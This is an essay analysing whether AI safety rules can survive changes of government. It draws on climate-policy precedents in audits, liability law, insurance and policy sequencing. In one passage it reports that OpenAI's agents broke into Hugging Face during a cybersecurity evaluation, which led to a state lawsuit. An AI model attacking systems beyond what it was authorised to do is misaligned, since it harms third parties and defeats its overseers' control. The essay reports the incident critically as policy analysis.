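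Financial auditing is an encouraging precedent. After the accounting scandal at Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made listed American companies pay outside auditors to check their internal financial controls. The accounting profession defended the requirement, and larger companies still have to comply after several changes of the party in power. But regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for smaller companies until Congress permanently exempted them in 2010, and in 2012 Congress gave newly listed companies up to five years' relief. Accountants were also a large, organised profession long before 2002, unlike AI auditors today.

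An audit rule creates little work for auditors if companies can easily decide that it doesn't apply to them. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools to screen applicants to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the institute Data & Society checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law leaves employers to judge whether it covers their software, so many could decide that it didn't.

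Auditors would also fight repeal of the rule, but they might welcome softer standards, which bring the same fees for less trouble. Because the developer chooses and pays its auditor, a strict auditor risks losing the client to a lenient one, as happened with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Having a regulator assign the auditors, or pay them from a levy on developers, would reduce the problem.

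The other danger is that the duty takes effect before anyone can carry it out. Faivre and Cen describe the tools for auditing and evaluating AI as immature, and governments struggle to compete with companies for people who can build them. The EU postponed its high-risk rules because, it said, technical standards weren't ready, and a shortage of qualified auditors would give a government the same excuse. Grants for testing methods and training are more useful for making the duty workable than for winning political support.

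A mandate looks like a faster way to create defenders than public spending, but the evidence is thin. Nobody seems to have published figures on how much frontier evaluators earn, or how much of that comes from developers rather than governments. No audit requirement for frontier models has been through a change of government either. Illinois should provide the first useful evidence, because its lobbying records will show whether audit firms lobby when a developer first asks the legislature to loosen the rule.

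## Is liability safer from elections than taxes and mandates?

Long-standing American law on negligence and defective products is probably harder for a new government to remove than any tax or mandate, partly because trial lawyers have had a lobby for decades, while AI auditors would have to build one from nothing. New liability laws have done much worse. Since 2024, federal judges have struck down New York's climate superfund law, California's governor has vetoed an AI bill with liability provisions, and the European Commission has withdrawn an AI liability directive. The older law is also seriously limited as protection against AI, because no company could pay for the worst disasters.

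### How liability works

Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them care, fell short of it, and caused their loss by doing so. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test in 1947. In its modern form, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

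Suppose a safety test costs a developer $2 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. The test reduces expected harm by $5 million, so skipping it would be negligent.

Under strict liability, a firm that blasts rock with explosives pays for the damage it causes no matter how careful it was. A developer under the same rule would owe the $500 million even if it had run the test. Product liability applies to defects, such as a missing warning or a dangerous design that the maker could feasibly have avoided. American courts still disagree about when software counts as a product.

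### Why it is hard to vote away

Judges developed most liability law over centuries, so it applies to a new technology without a new statute. Its opponents have to assemble a majority to remove it. Unlike the EU's rules for high-risk AI, it has no start date for them to postpone, and no regulator whose budget they can cut. Congress used a budget bill to set the fuel economy fines to zero, but that almost certainly wouldn't work for liability, because damages that one private party pays another barely affect the federal budget.

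America's 1980 Superfund law, passed to clean up toxic waste sites, allows a rare comparison of a tax with liability within one programme. It taxed oil and chemicals and made companies strictly liable for cleaning up sites they had polluted, even if the pollution predated the law. The tax expired at the end of 1995, and Congress took more than 25 years to restore it. The liability rules had no expiry date and stayed in force throughout.

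Trial lawyers also have a financial reason to defend liability. They usually take about a third of what their clients win and nothing if they lose, so any limit on damages cuts their income. House Republicans passed caps on medical malpractice damages several times in the 2000s, and the bills died in the Senate.

The lawyers have lost many fights in the states, though. In the early 2000s malpractice insurance became much more expensive, and doctors blamed lawsuits. In 2003 Texas capped what patients could recover from doctors for pain and suffering at $250,000, and voters approved a constitutional amendment protecting the cap, 51% to 49%. More than half of the states now cap some malpractice damages. Liability can therefore provoke a backlash once people pay for it through a regular bill, even if only one profession pays.

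### Oil companies in court

Since 2017, American states, cities and counties have sued oil companies under this old law. Most of the suits allege that the companies misled the public about climate change, and many seek money for the damage it causes. By September 2026, eleven states, the District of Columbia and dozens of local and tribal governments had active cases, according to *Big Oil Immunity Bill Will Be Considered in House Committee Wednesday*, from the campaign group Center for Climate Integrity.

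These suits are hard to win. Everyone's emissions mix in the atmosphere, so no city can trace a flood to one company's oil. The companies also argue that the suits amount to regulating global emissions, which they say is a matter for the federal government. Trial judges in Maryland and New Jersey have dismissed such suits, while courts in several other states have let similar ones proceed.

The Supreme Court is reviewing a climate suit that Boulder, Colorado, and its county filed in 2018 against Exxon Mobil and Suncor Energy. Colorado's highest court let the case continue in 2025, and the companies appealed. The justices heard arguments on 5 October 2026, and their ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). They had not ruled by early December.

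The oral argument did not make clear how the Court will rule. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* reports that the justices seemed reluctant to hold that the Constitution forbids such suits, but doubted whether the suits could be sustained. Law360's *Justices Fret Any Climate Tort Ruling Will Open Pandora's Box* reports that they also struggled to distinguish the suits from the tobacco and opioid cases. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, treats the outcome as open. Justice Samuel Alito has recused himself, so a 4–4 tie is possible, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place without settling the matter for other states.

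If the Court rules that the Clean Air Act blocks Boulder's claims, that would have little effect on AI developers, since Congress has passed no comparable AI statute. A broader ruling that a state can't apply its own law to worldwide activity would be more useful to a company whose model runs in every country.

The Trump administration asked the Court to end the Boulder case (Thakore and Kim, 2026, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*). Its position is awkward because a main argument against the suits is that the Clean Air Act already puts greenhouse gases under federal control, yet the EPA denied having that power over vehicles when it repealed its own limits in February.

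Elections can also end a public lawsuit directly. Puerto Rico's government sued oil companies in 2024 and dropped the case in 2025, a few months after a new governor took office. Puerto Rican towns had brought a separate suit, which the new governor couldn't withdraw. Liability is unusual because many people can enforce it without the government's help. A president can end enforcement of fuel economy rules by leaving the agency idle, but has to persuade the courts or Congress to stop lawsuits brought by others.

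### The climate superfund laws

Vermont in May 2024 and New York that December tried to avoid the need to prove which company caused which storm by passing laws modelled on the 1980 Superfund law. Under New York's Climate Change Superfund Act, companies each responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions from 2000 to 2024 would together have paid $75 billion over 25 years for flood defences and other adaptation. The state would have divided the bill in proportion to emissions, so a company with 5% of the covered total would have owed $3.75 billion, or $150 million a year.

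A court ruled against New York's climate superfund law before anyone had been billed under it. *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that 22 Republican state attorneys general and the US Chamber of Commerce sued in February 2025. On 31 August 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that the Clean Air Act and the federal government's power over foreign affairs overrode the law. She relied on a 2021 appeals court decision against New York City's suit over climate damage, and found "very little daylight" between that suit and the new statute.

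A second federal judge, Kevin Castel, reached the same result on 23 September and permanently barred New York from enforcing the law. The law's first payment notices had been due by June 2028 (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*). Barack Obama appointed Sannes and George W. Bush appointed Castel, so the appointing president's party alone doesn't explain the rulings. New York could still appeal.

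A separate federal lawsuit was challenging Vermont's law when Sannes blocked New York's, according to the Justice Department's *New York Judge Blocks State of New York’s Unconstitutional Climate Superfund Act* (2026). The Vermont law's prospects look poor, because the 2021 decision that guided Sannes also binds federal judges in Vermont. Brown (2026) notes in *Judge blocks NY ‘climate Superfund’ law in closely watched case* that the New York ruling could make other states hesitate too.

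Voters had no say in this. New York's Democrats kept the law and defended it, but its opponents only needed to persuade a federal judge. The statute was also easier to block than the lawsuits it was meant to improve on, because one injunction stopped the whole programme, while opponents of ordinary lawsuits have to win case by case or obtain a Supreme Court ruling.

| Climate measure | Status in late 2026 |
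|---|---|
| Boulder's suit | Argued at the Supreme Court on 5 October, no decision by early December |
| Other state and local suits | Dozens active, but a ruling against Boulder could end many of them |
| New York's superfund law | Two federal judges struck it down |
| Vermont's superfund law | Federal lawsuit pending at the end of August |
| Federal bill to shield oil companies | Went to a House committee in September |
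| State laws shielding oil companies | A growing number of states have passed them |

### Shields last too

A liability shield is a statute that protects an industry from certain lawsuits. The Stop Climate Shakedowns Act would give fossil fuel companies broad immunity from climate suits and climate superfund laws. Harriet Hageman introduced it in the House and Ted Cruz in the Senate. The Center for Climate Integrity traces the bill to a lobbying campaign that lasted more than a year, in which 16 Republican attorneys general proposed copying a 2005 law that protects gun makers.

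Opposition to the liability shield has been broad. Ten governors wrote to Congress against it, and *Dem governors lobby against fossil fuel liability shield* (Clark, 2026) describes the campaign behind them. A poll that the Center for Climate Integrity cites found that 53% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats opposed a shield. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the centre supports the lawsuits and most people have probably never considered the question. The bill is unlikely to pass soon, since Democrats take over Congress in January 2027.

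But a liability shield only has to pass once. The 2005 law that protects gun makers and dealers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns passed the Senate 65 to 31. Democrats have since controlled Congress and the presidency twice, from 2009 to 2010 and from 2021 to 2022, without repealing it. Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from most suits over what their users post, has lasted even longer, although leading politicians in both parties have attacked it. The veto points that make liability hard to repeal also protect these shields, and the companies that benefit from them are better organised than the people who might someday be injured.

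Congress can also make suing harder without granting anyone immunity. Gearino and Lavelle (2026), in *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions*, report that a permitting bill that cleared Congress on 1 December 2026 had support from clean energy and fossil fuel advocates. The journalist Emily Sanders (2026), in *How the Senate permitting bill would weaken courts*, wrote in November that the Senate's bill would curb challenges under the National Environmental Policy Act, which opponents have used against pipelines and data centres. Those challenges contest government approvals and don't seek damages, but few people who care about compensation would think to look for limits on lawsuits in a permitting bill.

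### New liability laws for AI

California came closest to writing liability for catastrophic AI harm into law. Its 2024 bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Legislators narrowed the bill several times. In August 2024, after criticism from Anthropic and others, they largely barred the attorney general from seeking penalties before a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard. A first violation carried a maximum penalty of 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

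Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it applied to models based on their size, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings. Its successor, SB 53, adds no liability for the harm itself. Neither the veto nor SB 53 changed existing tort law, so Californians injured by an AI system can still sue for negligence.

The AI liability directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 also failed. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement.

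A less conspicuous reform survived, the EU's 2024 revision of its general law on defective products. It expressly covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims don't have to prove fault, and a court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The law excludes purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help someone whom an algorithm wrongly refused a loan, but it does part of what the withdrawn directive was meant to do. It may have survived partly because it applies to products of all kinds, which left the AI industry with little reason to treat it as an attack.

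American legislators have proposed laws in both directions:

- California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant from escaping responsibility by arguing that its AI acted autonomously.
- California's SB 243, in force from the same date, lets people sue the operators of companion chatbots that break its safety rules, for at least $1,000 per violation.
- Rhode Island's S 358 would have made developers strictly liable for many injuries to people who weren't using the model. It did not pass in 2025.
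- California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. It stalled in 2025.
- An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 people or more, provided that they published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported it in 2026.

In 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Dick Durbin proposed a federal right to sue over defective AI. The same year, Republican senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting developers from liability when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless they pass first.

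The two liability expansions that became law are modest. One rules out a legal defense, and the other mainly covers companion chatbots, so parents are an obvious group to support it. Proposals about catastrophes have not had similar supporters.

### Suits that needed no new law

Plaintiffs have been suing AI companies under existing law. A mother in Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let her claims proceed and treated the app as a product. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that decision.

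By October 2026 OpenAI faced more than a dozen private suits, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October, as Florida had in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to its protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

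California's suit against OpenAI comes closer to the risks that SB 1047 addressed. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The veto of SB 1047 two years earlier did not stop the state from suing over the kind of failure that worried the bill's supporters.

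These cases also have backers in both parties, since Florida's attorney general is a Republican and California's is a Democrat. An AI suit is easier to argue than a climate suit because the victim can often name the company and produce the conversation, while Boulder has to connect its wildfires to the defendants' share of the world's oil. The connection between the company and the harm would be weaker if criminals used a freely downloadable model that other people had modified.

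### The federal threat

Federal preemption is probably a greater threat to AI liability than any state election, though some federal proposals would have left ordinary law in place. The ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025 exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology, so most injury claims would presumably have survived it.

Federal safety rules could do more damage to liability, even if they don't mention lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't sue under state law over the design of a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration approved after detailed review. The device statute has a clause overriding state requirements that differ from federal ones, and the Court counted damages awards as state requirements. If Congress required AI developers to get approval before releasing a model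 and included a similar clause, a weak regulator's approval could become a defence in court. A clause preserving state injury claims would prevent this. The SAFE AI Act would go further with its own liability provision.

A company can argue that this is fair because a jury in one county shouldn't be able to impose a different standard on a company that followed federal rules. It can also argue that uncertainty about juries in fifty states could keep useful products off the market. Defenders of liability reply that a federal rule is usually a minimum and can go out of date while a product is on sale. That reply seems stronger for AI than for most products, because developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it.

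### When nobody can pay

Liability deters a company only up to the point of bankruptcy. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. If it considered only its finances, it would reject a precaution that cost $5 million a year and halved the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $50 million a year in expected harm.

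Bankruptcy hurts victims of smaller disasters too. The California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion in wildfire claims, and the trust for its victims has been able to pay only part of each claim. After a disaster that killed millions of people, courts and insurers might not function, and money can't compensate the dead.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a partial answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer causes a small accident through conduct that could have caused a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. If a model caused $10 million in damage in a way that also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the developer would owe another $100 million in punitive damages. The developer could pay that sum, and would have a reason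 to avoid the risk.

The idea depends on small accidents coming first, and on courts estimating probabilities that experts can't agree on. It would also require a substantial change in American law, which usually reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and rarely allows them to exceed nine times the compensation, compared with ten times in the example. A legislature could make the change, but the proposal would then lose liability's main political advantage, which is that it needs no new statute.

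The other common answer is compulsory insurance. A developer would have to hold enough cover to pay for a large accident, and insurers would charge careless companies more. They might also inspect models before covering them, as insurers have inspected industrial boilers since the nineteenth century. Voluntary cover looks inadequate so far. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though some people familiar with the policy put the figure lower. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude harm from generative AI. Insurers have little data for pricing a rare disaster, and they could still refuse to sell cover if a law required developers to buy it.

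Governments can get around that shortage, as the United States did with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor owners must buy private insurance, now $500 million for each site, and must all contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more. The insurance and contributions together come to about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants, and a similar incentive would be useful among AI developers. Congress has renewed the act repeatedly, most recently in 2024 for another 40 years.

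The nuclear industry accepted compulsory insurance because the act also limits what it can owe. Congress would decide whether and how to compensate victims for damage above the $16 billion. Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion. AI developers would probably ask for a similar limit and fight a bill that lacked one. They could also complain about regular premiums, as Texas doctors did. A law with a limit might well last as long as the nuclear act, but it would leave the largest disasters uninsured.

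## Which designs and which order of measures make repeal harder?

Lawmakers can influence how hard it is for a hostile future government to undo an AI safety rule. The designs with the best record of surviving either need a new law to remove them or leave firms with something to lose if they are repealed. Starting with cheap duties and adding strict ones later probably helps too, but governments took a decade or more to do this in climate policy, and they may not have that long with AI.

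Suppose each election has a 0.5 probability of bringing in a government hostile to a measure, and such a government repeals the measure with probability 0.9. The measure then has a 0.55 chance (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) of surviving one term and a 0.17 chance (0.55³) of surviving three. If a better design cuts the repeal probability to 0.3, the chance of surviving one term rises to 0.85 (1 − 0.5 × 0.3) and the chance of surviving three rises to 0.61 (0.85³).

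These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the repeal probability for any kind of AI rule. The calculation leaves out the chance that a measure is weakened rather than repealed, and it assumes that friendly governments never retreat, though Colorado's did. If friendly governments dropped the measure in one term out of ten, 0.61 would fall to 0.51. An unpopular measure could also help its opponents win elections, and if it raised their chance from 0.5 to 0.6, the 0.17 would fall to 0.10.

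### Veto points protect whatever came first

A second chamber, a presidential veto or a constitutional court gives opponents of repeal another chance to stop it. Germany's upper house did this for solar tariffs in 2012. But the same institutions, called veto points, also block new measures. The political scientist Madden, cited by Campos and colleagues, found that countries with more veto points adopted fewer climate policies.

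The survival calculation shows roughly when extra veto points are worth adding. Cutting the repeal probability from 0.9 to 0.3 makes a measure about 3.7 times as likely to last three terms. If the veto points also make it less than a quarter as likely to pass, supporters would be better off without them.

Veto points therefore mainly help whichever side gets its policy in place first. Britain phased out coal power quickly after 2015 partly because the coal industry had few institutional channels for blocking it, while German coal unions and employers had many. Congress has not yet passed a major law on frontier AI, so American veto points currently make one harder to pass. If Congress enacted a liability shield, the same veto points would make it harder to repeal.

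Electoral systems also matter, though AI legislators can do little to change them. Governments that feel secure in office are freer to impose costs now for benefits later. *Changing prices in a changing climate*, which covers 1988 to 2013, finds that closer electoral competition is associated with lower petrol taxes. Proportional representation also helped some countries keep their fuel taxes high after the 1970s oil shocks.

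According to the oil-shock research, *The Institutional Sources of Economic Transformation*, proportional voting and welfare states help governments impose costs on consumers, but governments rely more on independent-minded civil services and regular bargaining with organised business and labour to impose costs on producers. Most AI safety rules put their first costs on a few producers, so a country's voting system may matter less for these rules than it did for petrol taxes.

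The Conversation's *Energy transitions* argues that American attempts to cut oil imports in the 1970s faded because the country had winner-takes-all elections, a small welfare state and little coordination between government and business. This is too sweeping, since the 1975 fuel economy standards forced carmakers to redesign most of their models. The explanation fits the petrol tax better.

### Independent bodies and binding promises

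Many governments let an independent central bank set interest rates because politicians would be tempted to cut them before elections. An independent AI regulator could resist similar pressure to approve a popular model. Campos and colleagues doubt that the comparison with central banks works well for climate policy, because a central bank mostly aims at one number and soon learns whether it has missed. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty as a climate regulator, because it couldn't tell from a year without a disaster whether its rules had worked.

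Independence also depends on the law and staff that support it. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a 1914 law was meant to let presidents remove commissioners only for serious failings. Ireland and Finland borrowed from Britain's Climate Act, which has binding targets and an independent adviser, but Campos and colleagues report that the two countries' versions worked less well because monitoring and enforcement differed.

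Courts can bind a government more tightly when the duty comes from a constitution or a human rights treaty. In the Urgenda case, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for the state to cut emissions by 25% by 2020, which a new coalition could not simply vote to overturn. But the Netherlands met part of the target with foreign carbon credits. Courts can also rule against climate policies, as happened with New York's climate superfund law.

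Long contracts make a government's promise more believable, and firms then invest more. American state regulators set what electricity companies may charge. Once a company has built a power line, it can't move the line elsewhere, and the regulator can lower the company's permitted return. Lim and Yurukoglu estimated that a believable promise not to do this would raise the companies' long-run capital by 59%. A government that keeps its word can therefore create many more owners who would lose if the policy changed.

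AI safety rules rarely involve contracts, but a government could sign five-year agreements with outside testing firms or require safety tests in its own contracts to buy AI systems. The next government would have to pay to leave these agreements or wait for them to end. As with German solar panels, though, the contracts would protect only the work already agreed, not the policy of signing new ones.

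A rule can also lead firms to invest without any contract, if complying requires equipment or staff that they can't easily use for anything else. But the retroactive end of fuel economy fines has made such investment less likely, because AI developers may remember it when a new rule requires them to spend money early.

### How durable are EU climate laws?

The European Union's climate laws have lasted well by the simplest measure. Jordan and Moore (2022), in *The durability–flexibility dialectic*, counted 58 instruments that the EU adopted from 1992 to 2019, of which 48 were still in force in 2019. That is 83%, though the paper gives 81%, and Campos and colleagues repeat that figure.

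| Main purpose | Adopted 1992–2019 | In force in 2019 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting greenhouse gases | 25 | 24 | 96% |
| Energy efficiency | 26 | 20 | 77% |
| Renewable energy | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| All | 58 | 48 | 83% |

These figures show how rarely the EU abolishes a climate law, but not whether the laws kept their strength. An instrument counts as in force even if the EU has amended it heavily, and the emissions market went through three major reforms in the 2010s alone. The count also stops before the EU delayed its second emissions market and began to retreat from the 2035 car rule.

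Some of the removals were improvements. Binding limits replaced the only greenhouse gas instrument that disappeared, a voluntary agreement with carmakers. The EU also replaced its Biofuels Directive with a broader law on renewable energy. Both would count as failures in a tally of repeals.

Jordan and Moore attribute the record to what they call "active durability". The EU sets long-term goals, such as net-zero emissions by 2050, and keeps revising the policies meant to reach them. Many of its laws set a date by which the European Commission must review them or propose a replacement. Others adjust automatically. The Market Stability Reserve, for example, withdraws permits from the emissions market when there are too many.

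The EU's institutions probably also explain much of the record. Only the Commission can formally propose repealing an EU law, and both the Parliament and a large majority of national governments usually have to agree. Those governments change hands at different times, so the EU never faces an American-style handover in which a hostile party wins the presidency and Congress in a single election.

These hurdles did little to prevent weakening. The delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties went from proposal to law in about eight months. Survival did not guarantee results either. Jordan and Moore judge that the emissions market became politically too big to dismantle, but was too weak for most of its existence to put the EU on course for net zero.

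### What happens when elections interrupt a policy?

Di Benedetto, Wieners and von der Heydt (2024), in *Feasible Climate Policies in a Democracy with a Climate-Denying Party*, used a computer model to estimate how much damage repeal does. The model simulates one country with 50 firms that make machines, 200 that make consumer goods, and an electricity company that chooses between fossil and renewable plants. A Green party adopts strong climate policy whenever it governs, and a Brown party cancels all of it. The country votes every four years, and the Green party's chance of winning is

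0.5 + bonus for warming − penalty on the Green party if it governs (or + penalty on the Brown party if it governs)

Three degrees of warming gives the Green party 12 extra percentage points. The penalty on the governing party grows when unemployment is higher than it would be without climate policy, or has risen since the previous term. This unemployment penalty is based on past betting odds for American presidential elections. The governing party also loses about four points for each consecutive term in office, because voters tire of it.

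They then set a carbon tax high enough to hold warming below 2 degrees if the Green party always governed, and ran the model 50 times under each assumption about elections.

| Who governs | Warming under the carbon tax alone |
|---|---|
| The Green party, always | 1.8 degrees |
| Whoever wins a coin toss every four years | 3 degrees |
| Whoever wins under the voting rule | 3.5 degrees |

With no climate policy, warming reaches 4.8 degrees in 2100. Elections add 1.7 degrees of warming, of which the coin toss alone adds 1.2 by interrupting the tax and voters' anger about the tax adds the other 0.5. When the Brown party cancels the tax, the economy recovers, demand for energy jumps and the electricity company builds fossil plants that can run for 60 years.

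In one model experiment, the Green party spent the tax revenue on wage subsidies. Unemployment stayed near its normal level and voters stopped punishing the party, but this compensation did almost nothing to prevent repeal, and warming still reached around 3 degrees.

A mix of measures did better than the carbon tax alone. The mix that gave the fastest transition combined a high carbon tax on the machine makers, a modest one on electricity, public money for renewable plants and a ban on new fossil plants that the Green party announced 16 years ahead. The electricity company prepared for the ban by building renewable plants and paying for research that made later ones cheaper. A Brown government could postpone the ban, but the plants and the research remained. Elections made less difference to this mix than to the carbon tax alone.

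The model is seriously limited as a guide to durability because its Brown party always repeals everything at once. Policy design therefore can't make repeal harder in the model, and can only affect how much a policy leaves behind. The carbon tax raises unemployment to 17.6% in the mid-2020s, compared with 4.4% without it, and no real carbon tax has had an effect like that. Government spending on climate policy barely affects the wider economy because the model's state never runs short of money, which makes the policy mix look better than it should. Voters in the model care only about jobs, warming and how long a party has governed. Di Benedetto and colleagues say they want to explore how the system behaves, not to predict exact numbers. The finding that interruptions do more harm than backlash is more useful than the model's temperature figures.

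Safety research is probably the nearest AI equivalent of a renewable power plant. A new government can stop funding research on how to detect deception in models, but it can't erase the methods already published. Developers could stop using those methods, though, whereas a wind farm keeps running because it makes money.

### Subsidies first, penalties later

Sequencing means adopting measures in an order that makes the later, stricter ones politically possible. Jonas Meckling argued in 2015 that subsidies build support for a later carbon price, and he developed the idea with Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (2017). They point to California and the EU, which supported clean energy industries before they priced carbon.

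Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, called policy sequencing an influential narrative "without much evidence" beyond particular sectors and countries, then studied it in the G20 economies.

Driscoll suggests that the order of measures might matter more in the United States than elsewhere because its growth depends more on household consumption. Consumption accounted for 55.5% of American economic growth from 2009 to 2019, compared with 3% in Germany, where exports drove most of the growth. American consumption also uses a lot of fossil fuel, so a carbon price directly affects the main source of growth. Driscoll thinks this is why the 2009 climate bill failed in the Senate. He would first fund cleaner cars, homes and power grids, so that a later carbon price costs households less.

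*Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (2025), by Huilin Luo, Wei Peng and colleagues, uses a model of the American energy system to estimate the cost of delaying carbon penalties. In Peng's account, *What About Emissions?*, steady subsidies cut emissions by 32% between 2015 and 2030, while subsidies that stop and start cut them by 24%. A country that starts with subsidies would need a carbon price in 2050 to keep its total emissions the same as if it had begun with penalties, and that price depends on how long it waits to introduce them.

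| Path | Carbon price needed in 2050, compared with starting with penalties |
|---|---|
| Steady subsidies, penalties within 10 years | 11% higher |
| Steady subsidies, penalties after 20 years | Up to 40% higher |
| Stop-start subsidies, late penalties | 67% higher |

In this model, delaying the penalties by ten years is affordable, but delaying them by twenty is expensive. Subsidies also left oil and gas use high in much of the economy, because they made clean energy cheaper without making fossil fuels more expensive, so fossil fuel companies would still be around to fight the penalties. The model can't show whether subsidies make a carbon price easier to pass, which is the central political claim behind sequencing.

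Subsidies can also lose support before a government introduces penalties. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) warns that subsidies become more expensive as deployment and interest groups grow, and that their costs can fall unfairly. Britain closed its solar feed-in tariff for roughly this reason. A government relying on solar owners to demand a carbon price might have had to wait a long time.

### Disclosure, then audits, then licensing

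Subsidies are a poor first step for AI safety because few firms would depend on them for income. A requirement that costs firms little may work better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Costs Come First in a Reset Climate Agenda* argues that low-cost climate measures have the most potential to last, and gives emissions reporting as a prominent example. It adds that American support for young clean technologies lasted while support for mature ones did not. Wind farms and electric cars, which lost support, fit that pattern, but Congress also kept the tax credit for existing nuclear plants and extended the one for biofuels, though both technologies are mature.

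An AI sequence built on reporting might have three steps:

| Step | Duty on frontier developers | What it provides for the next step | Who would lose from repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | Documents that an auditor can check | Researchers and journalists |
| Audits | Pay an outside firm to check the plan every year | Trained auditors and tested methods | Audit firms |
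| Licensing | Get approval before releasing a model | | Licensed developers, who would face unlicensed rivals |

The American government's rules for its own AI systems offer some evidence that disclosure lasts. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces these rules through two changes of party. The first Trump administration told agencies in December 2020 to list their uses of AI. In a 2024 memorandum, the Biden administration also required agencies to notify people, let them opt out, and give them human review and appeals. The second Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025, keeping the lists, appeals and human oversight but dropping the requirements to notify people and let them opt out.

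The lists survived two changes of administration, but Trump's officials had created them, so their survival in 2025 is weak evidence that they are hard to repeal. A duty can also remain officially in force without anyone carrying it out. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements.

They also raise the best objection to starting with disclosure, which they call "legitimacy before protection". A government that publishes a list of its AI systems may win people's trust before it gives them any way to challenge a decision, and then fewer people press for one. In North Carolina, agencies already have to record their AI systems, while rules that would let residents contest a decision are still advisory. The state's plan says who is responsible for the missing protections and sets dates for them, mostly in 2026 and 2027,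 so it will soon be possible to test the objection there.

The same could happen with frontier developers, since a company that has published a long safety plan can argue that it is already regulated. Audits are more promising politically than disclosure because they create firms that would lose income if the rules were repealed. But audits depend on companies having disclosed plans specific enough to check, and an auditor can't check a promise to take "appropriate measures."

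### Is there time?

The sequence has partly begun. California's disclosure law has applied since January 2026, Illinois has required yearly audits, and the MONITOR Act in Congress would require approval before release. But these measures come from different governments, and no jurisdiction has gone through all three steps. If a country took two years over each step, licensing would start about four years after the first disclosures. That is longer than the two to three years that the World Economic Forum article on compute permits gives AI governance.

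The survival calculation can show what is lost by delaying licensing. Suppose a government can either pass licensing now, which a hostile successor would repeal with probability 0.9, or start with disclosure and audits, with licensing following automatically one four-year term later. Assume, generously, that the second option lowers the repeal probability to 0.3 throughout. The table gives the chance that licensing is in force in each term after the next election.

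| Term | Licensing at once | Licensing one term later |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Third | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Expected terms of licensing | 1.02 | 1.34 |

The staged version provides more protection than immediate licensing over three terms, but less over the first two (0.72 terms against 0.85). The choice therefore depends on when the danger arrives. Someone who expects the most dangerous models before about 2030 should prefer immediate licensing, even though it would probably not last. Sequencing suits climate policy better because the harm builds up over decades and deeper cuts later can partly offset a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted this year, whereas stricter rules after a catastrophic AI release cannot make up for it.

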